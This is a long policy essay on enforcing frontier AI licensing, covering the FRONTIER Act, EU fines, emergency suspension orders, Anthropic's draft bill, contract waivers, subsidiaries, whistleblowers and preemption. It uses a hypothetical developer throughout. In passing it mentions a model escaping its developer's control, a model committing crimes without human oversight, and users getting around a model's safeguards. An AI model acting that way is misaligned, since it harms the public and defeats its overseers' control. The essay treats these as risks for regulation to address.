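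Ayres and Braithwaite advised agencies to begin with persuasion. Many companies obey the law partly because they want to be seen as responsible, and an agency that punishes an honest mistake may lead a cooperative company to hide the next one. Persuasion also works better when the company knows the agency has severe penalties in reserve.

The approach depends on the agency dealing with the same companies repeatedly, so it suits an industry with so few leading developers, but it works less well when the harm is irreversible. If Larkfield were about to publish its model's weights without permission, a warning followed by a small fine would be useless, because nobody could take the weights back. A licensing statute should therefore let the agency skip the milder steps when waiting could lead to permanent harm.

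The July text of the FRONTIER Act has mild penalties and very severe ones but not much between them. When a verifier recommends that a very large developer fix a weakness, the developer has to report how it will respond. The bill sets a fine for failing to respond or responding misleadingly, but no express fine for rejecting the advice. The Commerce Department might fill this gap through its regulations on corrective action. A model can be suspended only if the risk is catastrophic. A LessWrong post, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, complains that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events, since three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report need not involve any harm.

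That complaint is slightly overstated, because the bill requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If Larkfield's framework promised a night shift, the attorney general could seek a fine and a court order to restore it. But a developer whose framework promised very little could reject good advice without violating the framework.

### What a million dollars a day would deter

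The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine is up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, also had penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The largest developers could easily afford this fine. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. The figure is unaudited. At that rate, a single violation that lasted a whole year would cost $365 million, or about 0.6 percent of revenue.

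For a company that considers only money, a fine deters a violation if

p × F > G,

where F is the fine, p is the chance of having to pay it, and G is the gain from the violation. Suppose that Larkfield has grown to this size and can release a model 30 days early by skipping a test that its framework promises. The early release would earn an extra $240 million. The maximum fine for 30 days is $30 million, so Larkfield would come out $210 million ahead even if officials were certain to catch it. If they had only a one-in-four chance of catching it, the fine would have to be $32 million a day to cancel the gain.

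Prosecutors could increase the total penalty by treating each skipped test as a separate violation. They could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to comply that a judge can enforce with further penalties, so Larkfield could not just pay the fines and keep skipping tests. But an injunction does little about a violation that ends before anyone discovers it, as this one probably would.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies the American and European limits to the same $240 million gain, although the limits cover different violations.

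| Limit on the fine | Most that 30 days could cost | Chance of punishment that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties: $1 million a day | $30 million | None, even if punishment is certain |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order: $10 million a day | $300 million | 80 percent |
| EU AI Act: 3 percent of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | About 12 percent |

The EU limit looks much more effective, but it is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags behind a company that is growing quickly. If Larkfield's turnover had been only $10 billion that year, the limit would be $300 million, the same as in the second row. The limit is also low for a company with no sales. The earlier version of Larkfield, which spent $12 billion on AI and sold nothing, would face a maximum of €15 million. Basing the limit on spending or turnover, whichever is higher, would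 solve this problem.

A flat daily fine has the opposite fault, because it is trivial for the largest developers and crushing for a newcomer. If a company had taken in $51 million over three years, a year of fines for one violation would be about seven times that amount. Officials could ask for less than the maximum, but the newcomer would have to rely on their restraint.

The Commission's powers over these models took effect in August 2026 and go beyond fines. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. It may first hold talks with the provider and make any promises the provider offers binding, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers. Four months is too short to conclude that it won't,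 since an investigation starts with requests for information and may not become public for some time.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. To do so, the Secretary must find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," put the facts and reasons in writing, and consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, whose agreement is not required. If the department has published methods for judging the risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them.

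The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now or soon, but the disaster could be a year away. If Larkfield's safeguards were visibly failing, the Secretary could probably act before anyone had planned an attack. A court might read the definition more narrowly, because Congress put "emergency" in the power's title and so probably did not intend it for distant dangers.

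The Secretary can issue a provisional order before completing the finding, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.

Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order suspending Larkfield's model, and Larkfield receives it on March 1. Larkfield has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show Larkfield the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision. The provisional order expires by April 15 at the latest, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

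To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must complete the finding and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time, based on the current facts. Larkfield can apply to end the order and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days and publish the final ones, with sensitive details removed.

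Larkfield could not ask a court to decide whether the provisional order was reasonable until the Secretary issued a final order, though it could bring a constitutional claim sooner. If the provisional order expired first, a court might never consider whether the evidence had justified it. A 45-day order covering all the models of a company with $65 billion in annual revenue would stop about $8 billion of sales, far more than any fine in the bill is likely to cost the company.

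After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, "arbitrary," or "capricious." This standard usually favors the government because a reasonable decision can stand even if it is wrong.

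The bill also tries to stop developers from evading an order by making small changes to the model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order covers any version made by adjusting the suspended model's weights, shrinking the model to run on cheaper hardware, or merging it with another model. It also covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. This prevents Larkfield from using the dangerous model to train a new one with the same skills, but it could also block a harmless successor, because developers now routinely train models on text that older models produced. The bill does not define "substantial part," so one order could delay much of a company's future work.

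An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them evade it. An unrelated user who had already downloaded an open-weight model would probably be free to keep using it. Anyone bound by an order who deliberately breaks it could face a fine and up to 10 years in prison. The threat of prison matters because executives may not mind spending the company's money on fines but would have to serve a prison sentence themselves.

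Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent a repeat of the June export controls. But the rule applies only to officials who cite that risk, so an official who cited a smaller danger to national security might still be able to use export law, without the hearings or time limits in section 8. Congress could fix this by extending the rule to every restriction based on a model's dangerous abilities. Representative Trahan's revision may change these terms.

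### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a federal judge, and only the Commerce Department could request it. The draft's thresholds for deaths and damage match those in the FRONTIER Act, but it covers fewer dangers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the draft, the risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers help with chemical and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

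*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest account of the court procedure. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A sensible judge would consider it anyway, since that danger is the reason for the case. But a developer's lawyers would point out that Congress had left it off the list of harms to consider.

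Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law, partly because the draft would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He considers its provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft would let the government "block or deter" dangerous releases, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

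Anthropic's experience in June helps explain the draft. Hyperdimensional's *leviathan waking* describes how officials learned that users could get around some of a model's safeguards, demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model, and imposed export controls when the company did not. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of heavy regulation quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, warned that such unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models." Requiring officials to show a judge their evidence before acting would be a strong protection against an official with a grudge.

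The FRONTIER Act guards better against delay. If criminals were using a model to attack hospitals on a Saturday night, the Secretary could order its developer to cut off access at once, whereas under Anthropic's draft the department's lawyers would first have to persuade a judge. That might take only hours, since federal judges can grant temporary orders that quickly in other kinds of case. But the department would have to prove a technical claim about a new model to a judge who had probably never seen one tested. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has yet caused harm on the scale the draft requires, so the judge would also have no earlier disaster to use as a comparison.

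The 72-hour limit on emergency orders in Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint seems better than either bill. The government could issue an order on a Saturday night and would have to defend it in court the following week. A mistaken or spiteful order might cost a developer a few days of sales, or somewhat more if the judge needed time, compared with up to 45 days under the FRONTIER Act. But a judge with only a few days to study the evidence may simply trust the government, so the court would need its own technical advisers.

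Anthropic has said it will revise the draft. On October 18 its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would reconsider the risk thresholds and clarify how the government could block a model, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). According to the same report, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected from the other side because he thought the draft would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups.

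### Whether an agency would dare to withdraw a license

Withdrawing a license also harms the company's customers. If hospitals, schools and tax offices used Larkfield's model every day, the agency would face strong pressure to leave it running, and Larkfield would know this. The threat of withdrawal might be least believable against the largest developers, whose failures could do the most damage.

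California had this problem with Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies energy to about 16 million people. Its equipment started a wildfire in 2018 that killed 85 people, and the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. In 2020 the state's utility regulator adopted six steps of increasing oversight for PG&E, ending with the possible loss of its license. The regulator put the company on the first step in 2021 for neglecting to clear trees near its most dangerous power lines. PG&E kept its license throughout, since its customers could hardly do without electricity while the state found another supplier. Larkfield's customers could switch to a rival's model, though the switch might be slow and expensive, so the threat to take away Larkfield's license is more believable.

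Partial suspension makes the threat easier to carry out. Suppose Larkfield's model has 100 million users, each of whom would lose $2 a day without it. A 30-day suspension would cost them $6 billion. If the model had a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster in that time, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and an agency that compared these figures would leave the model running. Now suppose the agency suspends only computer security work, which makes up 2 percent of the model's use and 90 percent of the danger. This would cost users $120 million and prevent $900 million in expected harm. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agency that can restrict part of a model may act where one that can only shut it down would not.

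Under the FRONTIER Act, an order can apply to particular people, purposes or means of access. Such an order works only if the developer can separate them from the rest, which Anthropic could not do with foreign users in June. A license could therefore require developers to show in advance that they can switch off a dangerous ability, or limit it to customers whose identity they have checked, without shutting down the rest of the model.

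The June episode is weaker evidence that an agency would suspend an established product. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the directive came only three days after the public release, so few customers could have depended on the new models yet. But the episode suggests that new models are a good target for penalties. An agency could let Larkfield keep selling its old model while refusing to license the next one until the company had fixed its safety problems. Existing customers would keep what they already had, but Larkfield would fall behind its rivals within months, and its investors would notice. Refusing the next license may be the most believable severe penalty available, although it would not address a danger in the model already on sale.

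To address that danger, the agency would need a way to keep essential services running, as regulators do when a bank fails. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually closes a failed bank on a Friday, and another bank often serves its customers from the following Monday. The largest banks must also file plans for their own orderly failure. The agency could likewise require an AI developer to keep an older, safer model ready for hospitals and public bodies, and to help customers move their data and software to another supplier.

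Moving to another model is harder than moving a bank deposit, because a hospital that has spent a year testing one model cannot assume that another will read its records equally well. Rivals might also lack the computing power to take on millions of new users in a weekend. Larkfield's chips would be idle, so the agency could let Larkfield run the older model on them or have it rent them to a rival. Regular rehearsals, in which a few public bodies switched to the backup for a day, would show whether the plan worked before anyone had to rely on it.

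## Rules that contracts and company structure cannot remove

A company can blunt a fine by making someone else pay it, and can avoid a duty by moving its model to a subsidiary that the duty doesn't cover. Larkfield might also ask its users to give up their right to sue, ask its engineers to promise silence, and write a safety policy that it can change at will. Many of these arrangements are legal unless a statute forbids them, and recent AI laws and bills forbid only some of them.

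### Which duties should be mandatory

*Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), by Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner, is mainly about default rules, but it also sets out the standard justification for mandatory rules, which it calls "immutable." It noted that scholars broadly agreed on two reasons for such rules. They protect people outside the contract, who may be harmed by it without having agreed to anything, and they protect parties to the contract who cannot protect themselves, perhaps because they don't understand the terms or have no real power to refuse them.

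The first reason supports most of the duties in a frontier AI license, including testing, safeguards against misuse, protection of the weights, incident reporting and the ability to shut a model down. If a customer offered Larkfield more money for early access without the usual tests, both companies might gain, but people who lost power in a resulting blackout would have had no say in the deal.

The second reason applies to ordinary users, who rarely read the terms they accept, and to employees, who often sign secrecy agreements before they know what they will see at work. It supports clear warnings, a right to sue for serious injury and protection for employees who report dangers. The reason is weaker for a senior engineer with her own lawyer and several job offers. If the law were protecting only her, it could let her accept money to stay silent about dangers. The better reason to forbid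 such agreements is that her silence could endanger other people, who get none of the money.

Neither reason justifies regulating everything in a developer's contracts. *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (Schwartz and Scott, 2003) argues that when a contract between firms does not harm outsiders, the state should follow the firms' preferences about the rules. On that view, the law has no reason to dictate how quickly Larkfield must repair an outage for a bank, or who owns the software the bank writes with the model. But it has a reason to stop them from agreeing to switch off monitoring for misuse, because misuse can harm outsiders.

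California's Civil Code has long had a general rule that people can waive a law that exists solely for their own benefit, but "a law established for a public reason cannot be contravened by a private agreement." A court could use this rule to strike down a waiver even if an AI statute did not mention waivers. The parties would first have to argue about whether the duty had a public reason, and a clause barring waivers in the statute would avoid that argument.

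### Terms that waive claims or pass on the cost

The best-known anti-waiver clause in American business law is section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs stock trading. It voids any contract term "binding any person to waive compliance" with the act or the rules under it. An investor who has signed away the right to sue for fraud can therefore still sue.

AI developers also use contracts to limit claims. The terms of use that took effect for OpenAI's American customers in December 2024 capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Business customers also had to indemnify the company, or cover its losses, when outsiders brought claims over their use of the service. Such terms are common in the software industry and seem reasonable for small losses such as a corrupted file, but they are harder to defend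 for large ones such as a blackout.

Waivers in user terms have limits even without a special clause. A waiver does not bind people who never used the model, because they never agreed to it. Private contracts do not bind the government either. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's agreement to arbitrate did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer.

Indemnities are a bigger threat to a licensing system, because they let the developer pay a fine and then recover the money. A breach of an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cost Larkfield up to $300 million over 30 days, more than the $240 million it would gain in the earlier example. If its business customers had agreed to cover half of any fine, Larkfield would pay only $150 million and come out $90 million ahead, even if it were certain to be caught. With s as the share that someone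 else pays, the earlier condition for deterrence becomes

p × F × (1 − s) > G.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have dealt with both problems by voiding contract terms that waived liability for violating the bill, made that liability harder to enforce, or shifted it to others in exchange for access to the developer's products. The rule against shifting liability would have voided the indemnity in the example but probably not ordinary insurance, since an insurer does not take on the risk to get access to a model. That seems sensible, because an insurer has its own reasons to inspect a developer before covering it. Legislators would still need to let a developer recover money from a customer that had deliberately disabled the developer's safeguards.

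The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no clause on waivers or indemnities. California's SB 53 has no general clause of this kind, and New York's RAISE Act appears to have none. Public officials enforce these laws, so the lack of a rule on indemnities probably matters more than the lack of one on waivers.

### Arbitration and the choice of another law

Courts can read an anti-waiver clause narrowly. In *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987), the Supreme Court held that section 29(a) did not void an agreement by a brokerage firm's customers to arbitrate, because the section protects the duties in the act and not the right to have a judge enforce them. But arbitration is usually private, so the public might not learn of a series of similar complaints about one model.

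Contracts can also name the law of another country. In the 1980s and 1990s, many Americans lost heavily on investments in Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and tried to sue under American securities law. Their contracts required them to sue in England under English law. Several federal appeals courts enforced those terms despite the anti-waiver clauses in the securities statutes, largely because they thought English law offered adequate remedies. Larkfield could similarly choose the law of a country with weaker duties. A court might refuse to enforce that choice if the foreign law gave victims no real remedy, but the victims would have to litigate that question before any court considered the blackout itself.

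A better model is the federal law that protects employees who report fraud at public companies. Congress amended it in 2010 so that these employees' rights cannot be waived by any agreement, "including by a predispute arbitration agreement." An AI statute could copy this wording and add that its duties apply no matter which law a contract says governs it. States have less freedom to restrict arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single it out for unfavorable treatment. Letting developers choose their regulator would go further than any of these contract terms, because it would change many duties at once.

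### Subsidiaries that own the model

Suppose Larkfield trains a model and then transfers it to a subsidiary with $50 million in assets. If an attack using the model does $2 billion of damage and a court holds the subsidiary responsible, the victims can recover at most 2.5 percent of their losses from it. A parent company is not usually liable for a subsidiary's debts. Courts can disregard the separation between them, but usually only after serious abuse, such as using the subsidiary to commit fraud.

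Johnson & Johnson tried something similar in 2021, when it faced tens of thousands of lawsuits over its talcum powder. It created a subsidiary to hold the talc liabilities and put it into bankruptcy two days later. An appeals court ended the bankruptcy in 2023 because the parent had promised to fund the subsidiary, which therefore was not in financial distress. That reasoning would give less protection to the victims in the Larkfield example, where the subsidiary has no such promise.

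California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have directed courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability. The structure also had to obstruct the recovery of penalties or damages. The first condition could be difficult to prove, because a company can usually find a tax or accounting reason for creating a subsidiary. The bill's final text also defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert," so companies that divided one training run among themselves could have counted as a single developer.

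Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would bind affiliates and successors, but the ordinary duties would be easier to avoid. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A subsidiary that receives a finished model has done neither, so it may have no duty of its own to report an incident. The bill would still require a large developer to update its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, so the Commerce Department would know who the new owner was.

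The part of the bill that limits state laws defines "developer" more broadly, to include a company that merely owns a model. Read literally, the subsidiary could escape the federal duties and still be protected from state ones. Congress could close this gap by using the broader definition throughout, or by placing the duties on anyone who trains, owns or operates a frontier model.

The bill's definition of an affiliate also has a gap. The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending toward its size thresholds, but it defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary." Federal securities rules cover control that is direct or through intermediaries. Without the word "direct," a subsidiary that Larkfield owns outright, with no company in between, might not count. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, and a court would probably reject such a strange result. Still,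 correcting the definition now would be much easier than arguing about it after a company had used it to stay below a threshold.

### Secrecy agreements and the OpenAI case

Employees are often the only people outside management who know that a company has skipped a test or ignored a warning. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, in some cases worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth.

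Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the provision should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published documents for the holding company that managed employees' shares. The documents, which Altman had signed, gave the company broad power to take shares back. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

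The case shows that a secrecy agreement can work without a lawsuit. The threat of losing their shares was enough to keep people quiet, and the ban on mentioning the agreement hid the problem from regulators and job applicants. OpenAI reversed its policy within days of the report, but the reversal would not have stopped another developer from using the same terms.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the freedom to raise concerns about risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a long quotation from the letter. The bill would have stopped developers, and their contractors and subcontractors, from preventing employees from giving information to the state attorney general or labor commissioner. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024),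 employees needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the rules or that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground would have covered reports about dangerous models even when no one had yet broken a law.

SB 53 kept part of this protection. It bars developers from making or enforcing a contract that stops certain employees from reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the authorities, or to a manager who can deal with it. The ban protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who found a problem while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. CSIS found no protection for employees in the RAISE Act.

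The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Under the bill as introduced, employees could not sign these rights away, including through an arbitration agreement. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that a single objection can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

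Representative Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's main sponsor, also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, which may be why his own bill has no protection against retaliation. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel through which any member of the public, presumably including an employee, could report a serious incident. Officials would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore one from a member of the public. Confidentiality would also do little to protect an employee if only a few people knew about the incident, because the company could easily guess who reported it. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, employees, who are best placed to see a violation, could report one but would have little protection afterward.

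### Safety policies and Anthropic's pledge to pause

Some safety duties come from policies that the company wrote itself. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

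Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest safety requirements alone. It replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

These reasons are serious, and Anthropic stated them openly. But the pledge was most valuable in the situation that led Anthropic to drop it, when keeping it would require sacrifice. Anyone who had relied on the pledge, such as an employee who joined because of it, had no way to enforce it.

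Anthropic's main reason is also an argument for a mandatory rule. If a company objects to pausing because its rivals would keep going, a rule that makes every rival pause under the same conditions removes much of the objection. Some of it would remain, because an American rule would not bind developers in China. Still, a company can support such a rule while refusing to follow it alone, much as a factory owner might support a pollution limit that would bankrupt her if it applied only to her factory.

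SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and to publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a document that the law doesn't enforce.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule about changes. If Larkfield deleted the night shift from its framework, it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days after the change. Such a rule would not have preserved Anthropic's pledge, because the company published its reasons. The bill offers some further protection, since regulations would set minimum requirements for every framework and a very large developer's private verifier would judge whether the rewritten version was adequate. If the verifier concluded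 that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have to tell the government within seven days, but it could not block the change.

SB 1047 relied less on the company's own promises. It would have required a developer's safety protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to check and to describe the procedure for changing it. More importantly, it would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the protocol contained. Larkfield could have deleted the night shift from its protocol, but it would still have had to keep the risk reasonable in some other way. The weakness is that nobody could know in advance exactly what a court would consider unreasonable.

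### Altering rules

A law can also let a company depart from a duty, but only through a set procedure. Ayres called the rules for such departures "altering rules". In *Altering Rules*, a 2025 article on corporate law, Rauterberg and Sanga argue that lawmakers spend too much time on whether companies may change a rule and too little on how. The article focuses on whose consent a change needs ("process") and whom the change binds ("scope").

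Their main example comes from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. In 2024 a judge there ruled that a company could not use a contract with a shareholder to take away its board's central powers. Within weeks, corporate lawyers proposed a statute to allow such contracts, and the legislature adopted it. Rauterberg and Sanga oppose both rigid bans and unlimited freedom. They would give shareholders who had not signed the contract a say, because it can harm them too. The episode also shows that a legislature can remove a mandatory rule at the request of the companies it binds.

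A developer can rewrite its own safety policy without anyone else's consent, although the change may affect millions of people. They can't all vote on it, so a public agency would have to decide for them. The table compares ways of weakening a safety duty such as Larkfield's promise to keep a night shift.

| Source of the duty | Who must agree to weaken it | When outsiders learn why |
|---|---|---|
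| Voluntary policy | The company | When the company chooses to tell them |
| Framework under the FRONTIER Act | The company, within any minimum set by regulation | Up to 30 days after the change |
| License condition with an altering rule | The company and the agency | Before the change, if the law requires public notice |
| Duty written into a statute | The legislature | During the legislative debate |

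Suppose Larkfield wants to replace the night shift with software that watches for misuse. Under an altering rule, it would send the agency evidence that the software works at least as well, and keep the staff in place until the agency decided. Larkfield could switch to better software without waiting for a new law, but if it only wanted to save money, it would have to defend the change to officials with no stake in its profits.

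The procedure should make it easier to strengthen a safeguard than to weaken one. Under drug law, a manufacturer can generally add a stronger warning to a label as soon as new evidence justifies it, while the FDA is still reviewing the change, but it needs approval before making most other important changes. Similarly, an AI developer could add a safeguard at once but would need permission to remove one. Some changes would be hard to classify, including Larkfield's, because software might catch more misuse than tired staff but miss a new kind of attack. The agency could treat doubtful changes as reductions if it were required to decide quickly.

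The right procedure also depends on whom the duty protects. California generally stops an employer from requiring someone who lives and works in the state to accept another state's courts or law, unless the employee's own lawyer helped negotiate the contract. This altering rule works well for a right that protects the employee, because a lawyer can explain what she is giving up. It would not suit her right to report a dangerous model, since her lawyer does not represent the people the model might harm.

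The FRONTIER Act already contains some altering rules, though it doesn't use the term. Developers must normally publish a report when they release a new model. If they release it under confidentiality agreements for security reasons, they can postpone publication, but they must send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of release. They can also remove sensitive details from published reports if they explain the omission and give the Under Secretary the complete version. In both cases the developer can keep information from the public only by giving it to an official. A similar rule for changes to safety frameworks, requiring developers to send notice before the change, would be a modest addition to the bill.

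### Whether mandatory rules preserve mistakes

The main objection to mandatory rules is that legislators make mistakes, and companies must then follow the bad rules. Companies can contract around a bad default rule, and lawmakers can learn from what those companies choose instead. When the rule is mandatory, nobody may legally try an alternative, so there is less evidence that a better rule exists. This problem is worse for AI than for most industries. For example, a 2023 statute that listed required tests for chatbots might have barely covered agents that act on their own, which caused the most serious incidents of 2026.

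One reply is to set the required result and leave the method open. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted private verification of AI, praises the FRONTIER Act for this reason. The bill sets one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets competing verifiers improve how they judge whether a developer meets it. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warned that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work."

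An outcome standard is easiest to apply when officials can observe the outcome, such as the level of pollution in a river. The verifiers would have to judge the developer's tests and safeguards instead, so an outdated method could persist under a flexible standard if every verifier used it. The bill would partly address this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's license when new technology made its methods obsolete.

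Another reply is to review the rules on a schedule, and the bill would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. But any change would have to go through the usual federal rulemaking process, which can take 240 days by the earlier estimate. If officials found a flaw just after one review and waited for the next, about 20 months could pass before they corrected it. The bill allows them to start changing the rules before the next review, and they would probably need to do so.

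Reviews also help only with the parts of a law that officials may change. Under SB 1047, a California agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could have changed the computing power threshold, but the bill fixed the minimum training cost at $100 million, adjusted for inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch.

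An expiry date is the strongest protection against a permanent mistake, because legislators must then act to keep the rule. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have ended its limits on state AI laws after three years unless Congress renewed them. The FRONTIER Act's own limits on state law have no expiry date.

Expiry dates can also end a useful law by accident. The federal law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a largely unrelated budget dispute, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. If a frontier AI licensing law lapsed for even a few weeks, a developer could publish model weights that nobody could later recall. Congress could reduce this danger by letting detailed testing requirements expire while keeping the duty to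 test and the power to stop a release.

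## How far a minimum reaches across states and countries

California, New York and Illinois wrote frontier AI laws before Congress did, so a federal statute has to settle what happens to state rules. Congress can override them, which lawyers call preemption. A federal floor overrides only weaker state rules, while a federal ceiling also overrides stricter ones.

### One audit rule under a floor and a ceiling

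The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to have an outside audit once a year. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft. That draft would have required an audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so a state could plausibly choose the shorter interval. Suppose that federal law requires a yearly audit and that Larkfield sells its model in three states with different rules.

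| State | State rule | Owed under a federal floor | Owed under a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Audit every six months | Two audits a year | One audit a year |
| B | Audit every two years | One audit a year | One audit a year |
| C | No audit | One audit a year | One audit a year |

Under a floor, State A's rule would give Larkfield two audits a year. Because an auditor examines the whole company, not just its sales in one state, customers in all three states would get whatever protection the second audit adds.

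These rules differ only in frequency, so a developer that meets the strictest one meets them all. If State A also insisted on its own approved auditors and its own tests, Larkfield would need a separate audit there, and its costs would rise with each state that did the same. Rules can also contradict each other. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA complained at a December panel about online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. A federal floor might not resolve a contradiction between two states' rules, since both might exceed it.

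### From the moratorium to the three-year freeze

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have put almost no federal rules in place of the state laws.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365. The order could not repeal state laws, but it created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as already preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

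Federal pressure may weaken or stop state AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any judge had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the senate majority leader opposing it, the article reports. Neither case proves that federal pressure decided the outcome, and businesses had their own objections to Colorado's law.

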